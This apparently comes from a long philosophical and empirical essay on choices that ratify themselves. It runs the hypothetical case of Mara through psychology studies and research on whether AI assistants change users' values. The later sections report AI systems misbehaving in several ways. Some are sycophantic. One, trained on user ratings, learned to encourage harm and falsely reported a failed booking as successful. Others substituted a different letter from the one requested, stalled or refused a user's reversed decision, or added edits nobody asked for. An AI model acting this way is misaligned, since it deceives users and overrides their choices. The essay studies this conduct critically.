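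Ruth Chang suggests another way to make a choice that a person's existing reasons leave open. By committing to one option, the person can give themselves an additional reason for it, and so become someone for whom choosing it is rational. Philosophers dispute whether the will can create reasons in this way. If it can, Mara could settle the choice between the job and the farm by committing to one of them, but her assistant couldn't make that commitment for her.

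Many people seem reluctant to settle such choices by calculation. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) asked participants to consider two possible partners, one who was the better match according to a method they were told to regard as accurate, and one who felt right. Participants strongly favoured the one who felt right, and they preferred intuition to deliberation in choices that they thought involved authenticity. The study suggests that many people would not want an assistant to make this choice for them, though it does not show that intuition leads to better choices.

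### Informing without recommending

An assistant that followed Paul would leave the decision to Mara and help her understand it. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere when people autonomously choose a transformative experience in order to discover who they will become.

To respect this duty, the assistant could inform Mara without recommending anything. It would tell her what farm winters are like, how the companion's maker earns money and which steps she could reverse. It could also show her how her ratings would probably change, and explain that a 10 is a forecast of her approval, not a measure of how good the life is. It would help her go if she then wanted to find out who she would become on the farm, and it wouldn't treat a preference to remain a lawyer as a mistake.

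Such an assistant should still tell Mara if it expects D to leave her unable to make friends or plan her own week. Someone who judges by her good would want it also to advise her against D. A defender of revelation could reply that she may understand the losses and still want to find out what that life is like. An assistant that combined concern for her good with doubts about comparing lives would warn her against D and leave S and G unranked.

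Even without making a recommendation, the assistant influences Mara by deciding what to mention first and whose experiences to describe. It can reduce this influence by giving the same kinds of information about each option and letting her ask questions before it shows her the predicted ratings. But not making a recommendation may itself favour S, because Mara stays in her job if she never decides.

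## What later approval shows about a life-changing decision

Mara's assistant could also tell her how people who have taken each path feel about it now. Suppose 95% of the lawyers who moved to a farming community (G) say they made the right decision. The move may have been good for them. But perhaps only lawyers suited to farming went, or perhaps farm life itself, or just having chosen it, led them to approve. Harman's argument that gladness is evidence only if it has the right source doesn't show where people's gladness usually comes from. Psychologists and economists have studied this in laboratory choices about holidays and faces, and in decisions about jobs, relationships and pregnancies.

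### What different studies can show

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people who took one path | Whether they approve, and whether their approval fades | Whether they would have approved of another path just as much |
| Ask people who went each way | Whether both groups approve of what they did | Whether the groups differed from the start |
| Assign people to paths at random | Whether the path itself raised or lowered their ratings | Whether they learnt something, came to value something else, or began to use the scale differently |

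Researchers could check directly whether the farm is self-ratifying for the farmers by asking them to rate their old jobs as well as the farm. They would still need random assignment to rule out that the farmers had always differed from other lawyers.

Even random assignment would not show that the approval is undeserved. If half of a group of lawyers were sent to farms at random, and only that half came to rate farm life more highly, the farm must have caused the change, but it could have done so either by teaching them something or by changing their values.

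Researchers can't order people to change careers, so they have randomised small choices in the laboratory and looked for cases where chance partly determines large ones.

### Liking something more after choosing it

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate household objects, choose between two that they liked about equally, and rate everything again. The second time, they rated the chosen object higher and the rejected one lower. A common explanation is cognitive dissonance, the idea that people ease the discomfort of giving up an attractive option by deciding that it wasn't so attractive. Another is self-perception, the idea that people work out what they like partly by observing what they choose.

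However, the same pattern can appear when choosing has no effect on preferences. Suppose someone slightly prefers Greece to Thailand but gives both a 4 because ratings are imprecise. Asked to choose, they will probably pick Greece. When they rate the two again, they will probably put Greece ahead. The gap between the ratings has widened only because the first ratings didn't show the preference they already had.

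Chen and Risen tested this objection in 2010 by having people rate paintings twice and only then choose between them. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) explains that ratings still rose for the paintings people went on to choose and fell for the ones they went on to reject. The choice couldn't have caused these changes, because people made it after both ratings. The review *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* concludes that the traditional experiment can produce this pattern even if people's true preferences stay the same.

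One way round the problem is to stop people's existing preferences from guiding the choice. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had 21 people rate 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6. They then told participants that the names of two destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to pick the left or the right one. Only strings of symbols actually flashed up. After each pick, the screen displayed two destinations and marked the one on the side the participant had picked. Participants later rated these destinations higher than before, but their ratings of the rejected destinations did not change. Ratings did not shift in two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, who knew a computer was making the choices.

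The evidence from this experiment is modest, because the difference between the changes for chosen and rejected destinations was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. According to a figure cited by Johansson and colleagues, four studies that dealt with Chen and Risen's objection found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small.

### Three years later

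Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, tested whether the effect lasts. This time people could see the destinations. Nineteen chose between pairs themselves, and another 20 watched a computer choose at random. Everyone rated the destinations again a few minutes later. Two and a half to three years later, nine people from each group rated them once more.

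After people chose between two destinations they had rated equally, they rated the chosen one higher, both immediately and about three years later. The increase was less than half a point on a six-point scale. When a computer chose for them, the choice had no detectable effect on their ratings at either time.

To check for the statistical artefact, the researchers asked the group that had watched the computer to make their own choices after all the ratings. This group's immediate ratings had already risen for the destinations they would later choose, so the artefact was present, but the rise was smaller than among the people who had chosen at the start.

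The long-term result depends on nine people who had chosen for themselves, and nobody in the study went on the holidays. Sharot and colleagues acknowledge that taking the holidays might have weakened the effect. They cite an older study by Vroom and Deci of business graduates choosing jobs. Once the graduates were working, they stopped overvaluing the job they had chosen but continued to think less of the one they had turned down. So the effect of choosing may last longest when people don't experience what they chose. The effect is also far too small to explain a change like Mara's, in which her rating of the farm would rise from 4 to 9. If real changes are that large, they must come mostly from living the new life.

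Other experiments suggest that the effect can disappear quickly. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one by Walster in which people chose between jobs. Four minutes later they seemed to regret the choice, after 15 minutes they favoured the job they had chosen, and after 90 minutes their ratings had returned to where they started.

Some of the change happens before people announce a choice. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, asked 178 people to choose between snacks and had some of them rate both snacks while they were still deciding. The gap between the two ratings had already widened by then, and it partly closed again soon afterwards. If this also happens in larger decisions, an assistant recording Mara's earlier values should ask for her ratings before comparing the options with her, because she may already have moved towards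 one of them by the end of that conversation.

### Taking advice and handing over the decision

If Mara's assistant recommends the AI companion (D) and she accepts, she may rate D slightly higher just because she made the choice. The holiday experiments suggest that D won't get this increase if she lets the assistant decide for her. A developer who wants high ratings therefore has an incentive to leave the final choice to the user, even if the system has already done most of the deciding.

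Approval of a delegated decision may still be biased. The computer in these experiments chose at random, and the participants knew that it was choosing for them. Mara might see a choice made by an assistant that has known her for years as an expression of her own wishes. The experiments did not test this. People can also come to value things that they didn't choose. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* gives the example of the endowment effect, in which people who receive an object at random ask a higher price for it than other people will offer.

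It may also be enough for Mara to believe that she chose. Participants in the blind-choice experiment believed they had chosen, though their picks had nothing to do with the destinations. An assistant that quietly arranged her options to make D the obvious one could benefit from her feeling that the decision was hers.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson and colleagues tested the effect of that belief more directly, with a card trick. They showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in only 11% of these trials. They detected no more than a third of the swaps, even counting those they noticed later or claimed at the end to have suspected.

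People sometimes defend a choice they didn't make, a phenomenon Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) call choice blindness. Their paper *Preference Change through Choice* describes people who said they had picked a face because of the earrings, when the woman they had actually picked wasn't wearing any. At a supermarket stand where shoppers compared jams and teas, fewer than half noticed when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

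The swaps influenced what people chose next. When they saw the same pairs of faces again, with no swaps, they repeated their original choice in 93.3% of the ordinary cases but only 56.6% of the swapped ones. When they hadn't detected the swap, they repeated it only 43.8% of the time, so more than half the time they chose the face they had originally rejected.

One possible explanation is that people had spent longer looking at the face they were defending. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people the rejected photograph for ten seconds without pretending they had chosen it. These people later repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who had defended a swapped photograph. Longer viewing could therefore explain at most some of the effect.

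An assistant that checks whether Mara approves of its advice therefore has reason not to rely too heavily on her explanations. She could give sincere and specific reasons for taking up the companion that had nothing to do with why she did so. Giving those reasons could even strengthen her preference, although the experiment didn't separate the effect of explaining a choice from that of believing one had made it.

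Choice blindness experiments with photographs of strangers can show only so much about choosing a career, since Mara would notice if she chose a farm and was given a job at a law firm. The effect may also be short-lived. When researchers repeated the face experiment in Singapore, they found no differences in attractiveness ratings two weeks later. Choice blindness is better evidence that people can misunderstand their reasons than that a trick can permanently change what they value.

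### Deciding by the toss of a coin

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) introduced some randomness into important decisions by setting up a website where undecided people could toss a virtual coin. The site collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job and 1,686 about whether to end a relationship. Levitt surveyed users two and six months later.

Two months after the coin toss, people whose coin came up in favor of a change were about 25 percentage points more likely to have made it than people whose coin came up against it. For important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, the difference was 11 points.

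Because most people ignored the coin on important matters, Levitt could not simply compare the happiness of the two groups. The effect of making a change is instead

(average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

In the formula, "heads" means that the coin recommended the change. It assumes that the coin affects happiness only through the decision. For important decisions the denominator is about 0.11, so if the heads group is happier by 0.1 points on average, the formula implies that making the change raised happiness by about 0.9 points. Small errors in measuring happiness are also multiplied by about nine.

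The table sets these estimates beside a simple comparison of people who changed with people who didn't, whatever the coin had told them.

| Decisions and time of survey | Simple comparison | Estimate from the coin |
|---|---|---|
| All, two months | Changers happier | Close to zero |
| All, six months | Changers happier | Change adds 0.48 points out of 10 |
| Important, two months | Changers about one point happier | Positive, but could be chance |
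| Important, six months | Changers about one point happier | Change adds about one standard deviation |

Two months after the coin toss, people who had made a change were happier than those who hadn't, but comparing people by how their coin landed did not confirm that the change was the cause. Those who made a change also differed in other ways from those who didn't. An assistant that learnt only from its users' reports could likewise credit the change without good evidence, and recommend upheaval because the people who had chosen it were happier. At six months, however, the comparison by coin result also favoured change, so the later reports were at least right about the direction of the effect.

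Levitt considered whether people were deceiving themselves, since someone who has left a partner may find it painful to admit that it was a mistake. About 30% of participants had named a friend or relative, whom Levitt also surveyed. These ratings showed much the same link between making a change and being happy. Friends and relatives are useful judges because the decision presumably had not changed their values. But they may only know what the person has told them, and Levitt had too few of their reports to repeat the estimate based on the coin toss.

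The participants were mostly followers of *Freakonomics*, Levitt's popular economics project. They were disproportionately young, male and well educated, and were willing to let a coin help decide their lives. Many never answered the surveys, and people who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply. The method could measure the effect of change only on people so undecided that a coin could sway them. It provides little evidence about Mara and the companion, because someone who rates an option at 1 would presumably ignore a coin that recommended it.

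A higher happiness score is different from approval of a decision. Levitt (2021) reports in *Heads or Tails* that people whose coin toss came up in favor of an important change were both happier and more satisfied with their decisions six months later. But the coin toss doesn't ensure that everyone uses the rating scale the same way. If leaving a job changes what people want from life, a 7 may mean something different to those who left than to those who stayed.

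### Having an abortion and being unable to have one

The Turnaway Study comes closer to showing how people judge both outcomes of a single life-changing decision. Between 2008 and 2010, its researchers recruited women seeking abortions at 30 clinics in 21 US states. According to *Perceived abortion stigma and psychological well-being over five years*, 452 of the women had an abortion in the last two weeks before their clinic's time limit. The clinics turned away another 231 who had come too late. The study also included women who had abortions in the first three months of pregnancy. The researchers interviewed everyone after about a week and then every six months for five years.

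In *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion*, Rocca, Samari and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 667 women who had abortions. Counting "don't know" as a no, they estimated that 97.5% thought it had been the right decision a week later, and 99.0% after five years. More than half had found the decision somewhat or very difficult. Five years later, 84% had mainly positive feelings about it or hardly any feelings, and 6% had mainly negative ones.

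Almost all of the women approved of their decision one week after the abortion, so five years of living with the result can't have produced that approval. They had also sought the abortion, so for most of them the earlier and later selves seem to have agreed. This agreement is better evidence for a decision than the approval Mara would give to the companion she now rejects. It isn't a full test of the earlier self's view, though, because the first interview took place after the abortion.

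How researchers phrase the question also matters. The Guttmacher Institute's *Both Groups of Women Experience Mixed Emotions* reports that 41% of the women who had abortions near the limit felt some regret a week later, while 90% felt relief. Many women must therefore have felt regret and still believed they had decided rightly. An assistant that treated any regret as a sign of bad advice would misread these women.

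In *The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women's Satisfaction*, Reardon, Rafferty and Longbons (2023) object that only 31% of eligible women took part and that a single yes-or-no question is a crude measure of satisfaction. They work with the Elliot Institute and the Charlotte Lozier Institute, which oppose abortion, but both objections are fair. If women with doubts were less willing to join, the 99% figure is too high for women in general. Low participation is a weaker explanation for why so few participants changed their minds. Reardon and colleagues' own survey used more detailed scales, but it asked women in their forties to look back on their abortions, so it too depended on judgments made long afterwards.

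The women whom the clinics turned away felt worse at first. After a week, half of them felt regret, and 49% felt relief. But their feelings about the refusal became less negative and more positive over the rest of the pregnancy and after the birth. In longer interviews, some said that bonding with the child, or good things that happened later, had made them view the refusal more positively. Women who placed the baby for adoption had more negative feelings. That would fit if attachment to the child explains much of the change, but these women may also have differed in other ways.

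These women grew more positive about an outcome they had gone to the clinic to avoid. In the holiday experiments, by contrast, ratings rose only when people believed they had made the choice. The two findings are compatible because raising a child takes years, far longer than the moment it takes to choose a destination. Together they suggest that letting an assistant decide would remove only a minor source of later approval.

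Later acceptance did not rule out harm from the refusal. *The Turnaway Study*, a commentary by the researchers, reports large economic and health losses among the women whom clinics turned away. It attributes these losses to the refusal because the two groups had been similar beforehand, including in three years of credit records. A planner who looked only at how the women's feelings improved would have missed these losses, just as Sen's planner would have missed the widows' poor health.

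Still, the study doesn't show that each outcome led the women who experienced it to endorse it. The researchers asked one group whether the abortion had been the right decision, and the other how they felt about not getting one. A woman can love her child and be at peace with what happened and still think the clinic should have provided the abortion.

### How much people change their minds anyway

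To tell whether a decision or an adviser changed a person's values, we need to know how much that person's answers would have varied without it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues measured this for moral judgments by repeatedly asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as their number of dependent children, their drinking before diagnosis and their years on the waiting list. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session.

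When participants saw the same case repeatedly, they departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the case, even though nobody tried to persuade them of anything. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour.

This amount of variation can easily look like influence. Suppose a developer asks users a hard moral question before and after a month with an assistant, and 30% change their answer. Someone who departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time will give two different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), even without an assistant. The developer would need a comparison group that answered the same question a month apart without using the assistant. Checking the direction of the changes would also help, because random changes should roughly cancel out across many people, while persuasion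 should move more people one way.

The variation was partly systematic, because some participants gradually gave more weight to the factor they already considered most important. They may have been working out what they thought or just getting tired, and their choices alone aren't enough to tell which. The statistical models that the researchers fitted to each person's answers were also slightly less similar the further apart the sessions were. Two weeks of hypothetical questions can't show how far people's values drift over the years in which they might use an assistant, so researchers would have to follow a comparison group for as long as they follow the assistant's users.

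## Whether AI systems change their users' values and are rewarded for it

Experiments on chatbots can supply the comparison group that such measurements need by giving some people one kind of assistant and others a different kind or none. Researchers have used them to test three claims that people often treat as one. The claim that AI systems change their users' opinions has good support. The evidence that they change their users' values concerns changes that lasted minutes, and the evidence that training rewards them for changing the people who rate them comes mainly from simulated users.

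### Opinions

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter their users too much. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted against the writer in every case, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

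The researchers then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In the first, people imagined being in one of these disputes and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, people who had used the sycophantic model rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They rated the model's responses about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

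The first experiment compared agreement with criticism, so part of the difference may have come from critical replies that made people doubt themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral AI. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so the results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that some of the effect in the first experiment came from having no one disagree.

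Cheng and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the exchange. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites research on longer-term effects. In an experiment by Teng and colleagues, people spent five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgments. Their judgments were still different two weeks later, while neutral chats had no effect. People found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. The paper also cites Costello and colleagues, who found that longer conversations with a language model lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, the reverse of what Bob's assistant did to him.

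None of this shows a change of values. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after seeing the evidence may care about the same things as before. A new verdict on a moral case is harder to classify, because the person may have changed their view of the facts or of what matters.

### Three weeks of agreement

Mara's AI companion (D) changed what she wanted from other people. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a similar effect on a small scale. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters such as relationships and habits with it every other day for three weeks.

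People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family. The sycophantic AI reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral AI. Its users were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Both effects are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations.

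Feeling understood seems to explain a good deal of this. People using the neutral AI felt less understood by it than by the people in their lives, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic AI the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. People also came to feel more understood by the AI over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

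In Mara's table, life with the companion lowers her ratings of the alternatives. The fall in social satisfaction looks like a mild version of that, but it is ambiguous. People may have come to care less about friendship, or they may care about it as much as ever but have learnt that a conversation can take less effort than their friends require. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure core values, so their results are compatible with both explanations.

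### Value priorities

Rahman and colleagues measured the values of 200 US adults, who gave advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. Each involved a conflict between personal interests and obligations to others. One person was considering a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked the city they lived in. A young man wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. Another had arranged to move away from a household that depended on him for rent and for the care of a disabled sibling.

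After advising on each dilemma, participants completed a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. It describes people who care about various things and asks how similar the participant is to each of them, from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted each participant's average answer, so that the results showed which values mattered most to that person and not how freely they gave high marks. They then calculated

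personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2.

Self-enhancement covers achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. A positive score means a person gives personal interests more weight than social ones.

Participants considered the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text about it. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending an action or arguing for any value.

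Personal focus nonetheless rose in all three chatbot groups. Relative to the people who only read, it rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change came from higher self-enhancement scores. Participants did not report caring much less about other people.

After the third dilemma, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. That stage took about six minutes, so the shift faded quickly. But the topic had changed too, and the shift might have lasted longer if people had kept thinking about the same dilemma. With 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small lasting effect. The conversations took a few minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may have caused part of the shift.

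Psychologists distinguish a person's general ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the values most active in their mind during a particular decision. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change which values are most active, but it gives no evidence that a chatbot changes the general ranking. However, Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, without AI, whose effects on people's values researchers could still detect four weeks later.

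A brief shift in values can still matter if the person acts on it. Suppose Mara discusses the farm (G) with a chatbot, starts to give more weight to her career, and turns down a place there that evening. By the next morning she has her old priorities back and may regret the decision. This is nearly the opposite of a self-ratifying option, because she judges the choice after losing the values that led her to make it. But if the developer asks for her rating at the end of the conversation, she gives it while her values are still shifted.

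In this experiment, the chatbots influenced participants' values and participants approved of them, but a participant's ratings did not clearly predict how far that person's values moved. Participants scored the chatbots on seven measures, such as trust and the quality of the responses. Together these explained 7.5% of the variation in value change, which could have been chance.

### Acting for the user

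An assistant that carries out tasks can affect the result without persuading anyone. Yang (2026) examined what happens when a user changes direction after a long conversation in *When History Overrides Intent*. Six models each spent ten rounds with a simulated executive, discussing a company's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then reversed the decision and asked for a letter carrying out the new one.

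Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter in only 4 of 45 runs, usually because it first asked the executive to explain or reconsider. GPT-5.5 wrote it every time. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 letters, so that conversation made the difference. Even when models did write the letter, 36% of the time they made changes that nobody had asked for, such as adding an apology.

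Giving too much weight to what a user thought earlier is lock-in on a small scale, whereas sycophancy gives too much weight to what the user thinks now. But users sometimes want to be held to an earlier decision, as Ulysses did. Yang found a public post by a programmer who wanted to learn and so had told an assistant never to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted.

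Yang then tested the effect on people. In an imaginary scenario, 360 participants invested $10,000 in a start-up and worked with an assistant on a letter supporting it. Yang had scripted all the assistant's replies. Later the participants decided to withdraw and asked it for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, it produced a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference, and 45 sent it. Participants in this group felt no more questioned or pressured than those whose assistant did as they asked.

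Of the 45 people who sent the substituted letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment, and 11 said they wanted to cancel it. The 34 resemble the people in the card trick who defended a face they had rejected, but the substitution does not account for everyone who approved. When the assistant wrote the correct letter, 43% of participants still ended up preferring suspension, compared with 70% when it wrote the substituted letter. The substitution therefore accounts for a difference of about 27 percentage points.

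Yang asked people what they wanted only after they had sent the letter, so some may have noticed the change and agreed with it before sending. The money was imaginary, and the study concerned one decision, not anyone's values. Still, the study shows that a completed task is weak evidence that the user got what they asked for. If Mara asked an assistant to resign for her, it could send her firm a request for leave instead, and later find her content to be on leave.

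### How users rate conversations that may distort their judgment

Laboratory studies can't show how often such influence occurs in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and a Claude model classified the conversations, though its classifications closely matched human ones on a test set.

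One study looked for conversations with AI that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A conversation could distort value judgments if the user handed moral questions over to the AI, for example by repeatedly asking who was right in a quarrel and accepting its verdict that their partner was "toxic". Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

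Besides measuring the potential for distortion, the researchers looked for signs that it had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, they had done something that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and then writing that it "wasn't me". The researchers found no case of visibly distorted value judgments in this sample.

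That last result is weak evidence about whether users' values changed, because the method relied on users recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation. A person whose values had changed thoroughly would see no problem to mention, so the method would miss the cases in which the change itself led the person to approve of it.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025.

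| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Higher for each of the three |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs of a distorted value judgment or action | Much lower |

Users therefore tended to approve of conversations that put their judgment at risk and of those that had apparently misled them. They disapproved when they could see that they had acted or judged against their own values. The low ratings in the last row are to be expected, because the classifier often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret.

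The data can't show whether users' approval changed later, because each rating covers one conversation and the researchers did not follow users across conversations. Someone who gave a thumbs up to a script for leaving their partner might have been grateful for it a year later or regretted it. The ratings also don't show that users preferred the risky reply to a better one, because they saw no alternative. Most of these users had asked for a verdict or a script and may have been pleased just to get one.

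### What models learn from ratings

If developers train a model on such ratings, it may learn to produce more of whatever earned them. The theorem on incentives discussed earlier shows that changing people can increase a model's reward over a long enough horizon, but not that a real model would learn to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether one would in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. They trained it towards replies the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process.

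Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a flight booking failed, the chatbot told the user that the booking had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when it mentioned an error.

The experiment closest to Mara's problem involved simulated users who were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to get these higher ratings by leaving out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead.

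The chatbot also learned which users to influence. In one version, where only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it recognised them from the information it had about them and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect the harmful behaviour.

These results show that training on user ratings can teach a model to manipulate the people who rate it. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose how the simulated users would respond and described the smoking scenario as unrealistic. The training also covered only one or two turns of conversation. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not noticeably increase. The simulation didn't test whether an assistant would reshape someone's values over a year.

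Studies with human raters provide some evidence of influence on beliefs. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF can teach models to mislead paid annotators about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, but can learn a lot about a user and adapt to that person's weaknesses.

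Commercial developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people prefer, and use its scores as the reward instead of relying on thumbs-up ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best. Choosing from more replies didn't much change how likely the selected one was to take over the user's judgment.

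This preference model therefore didn't reward such replies as strongly as the users' own ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either. The test used artificial prompts and one company's model, so other developers' training may work differently.

### Does the change cause the approval?

Most of the studies above measured a change and some form of approval, but did not establish that one caused the other. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, random assignment shows that sycophantic replies made people both more convinced that they were right and more pleased with the model. But people may have just enjoyed the flattery, and might have rated the model as highly even if their opinions had not changed.

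| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with AI change opinions | Cheng and colleagues, straight afterwards; other researchers, after two weeks | Shown for some opinions |
| They change the values people give priority to in a decision | Rahman and colleagues | Shown, but the change faded within minutes |
| They change core values lastingly | No direct measurement in these studies | Inferred |
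| Users rate sycophantic or risky replies highly | Cheng and colleagues; Sharma and colleagues | Shown by experiment for sycophancy; a correlation in real use |
| Users rate them highly because their values have changed | No direct test in these studies | Inferred |
| Training on user ratings can teach manipulation | Williams and colleagues | Shown with simulated users |
| Commercial chatbots have learned to change users' values this way | The preference-model test found no strong push in either direction | Inferred |

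None of these studies tracks both a lasting change in users' core values and their approval of that change. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest. Participants continued to find the sycophantic AI helpful while their satisfaction with other people's company was lower, so approval and a possible harm occurred together for weeks. But the experiment measured where people turned for advice and how satisfied they were, which may change even if their core values do not.

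A direct test would randomly assign people to different assistants and measure their values and their ratings of the options before they started using them and again some months after they stopped. If the assistants moved people's values in different directions, and each group then preferred what its own assistant had recommended, the advice would have led people to endorse it by changing their values.

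### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had come to regard GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The protests may reflect loyalty to something valuable, or approval that using GPT-4o had produced.

There is a good case for the first reading. People may have found GPT-4o a patient listener or a better partner for writing, and it is reasonable to object when a company takes away something useful at short notice. Dismissing the users' testimony because they were attached to the model would repeat the mistake that Barnes finds in discussions of disability. People also don't need months of exposure to like this kind of AI, because some already have a taste for it. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled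 AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly saying that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

The second reading has some support too. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues used disputes in which most people thought the narrator was wrong but GPT-4o had suggested otherwise, so the model did sometimes tell people what they wanted to hear. In the three-week study, people felt more understood by a sycophantic AI the longer they used it, which suggests that use can strengthen an attachment as well as reveal one. Such attachments aren't limited to GPT-4o, since Sharma and colleagues also found Claude users who treated the AI as a romantic partner, told it that nobody else understood them, and were distressed at the thought of losing it.

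Each reading could be true of some users, and both could be true of the same user. Grief for GPT-4o may be reasonable now that the model matters to someone, like the love Harman's mother of four would feel for a fifth child, but this doesn't show that becoming attached to it was good for them. The protests also came from the users who cared most, so we can't tell from them how many others had lost interest in the model or were relieved when it was removed.

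Asking the protesters again a year after they lost access for good would help but wouldn't settle the matter. If they still missed GPT-4o, that could be because it had been good for them or because they were strongly attached to it. If they no longer missed it, its influence might have worn off, or they might have stopped wanting it because they could no longer have it.

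## Ways to stop a recommendation from ratifying itself

Asking people again later can't settle why they approve, so a safeguard has to act before the approval forms or rely on other evidence. Mara's three options provide a test of such safeguards. She now rates her job (S) at 6, the farming community (G) at 4 and the AI companion (D) at 1. After choosing an option, she would rate it at 7 if it were S, 9 if it were G and 10 if it were D.

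### Asking the selves that an option did not produce

For each option, an assistant could predict how Mara's possible selves would rate it, leaving out the self that option would create.

| Option | Present Mara | Mara after S | Mara after G | Mara after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job (S) | 6 | left out | 2 | 3 |
| Farm (G) | 4 | 3 | left out | 2 |
| Companion (D) | 1 | 1 | 1 | left out |

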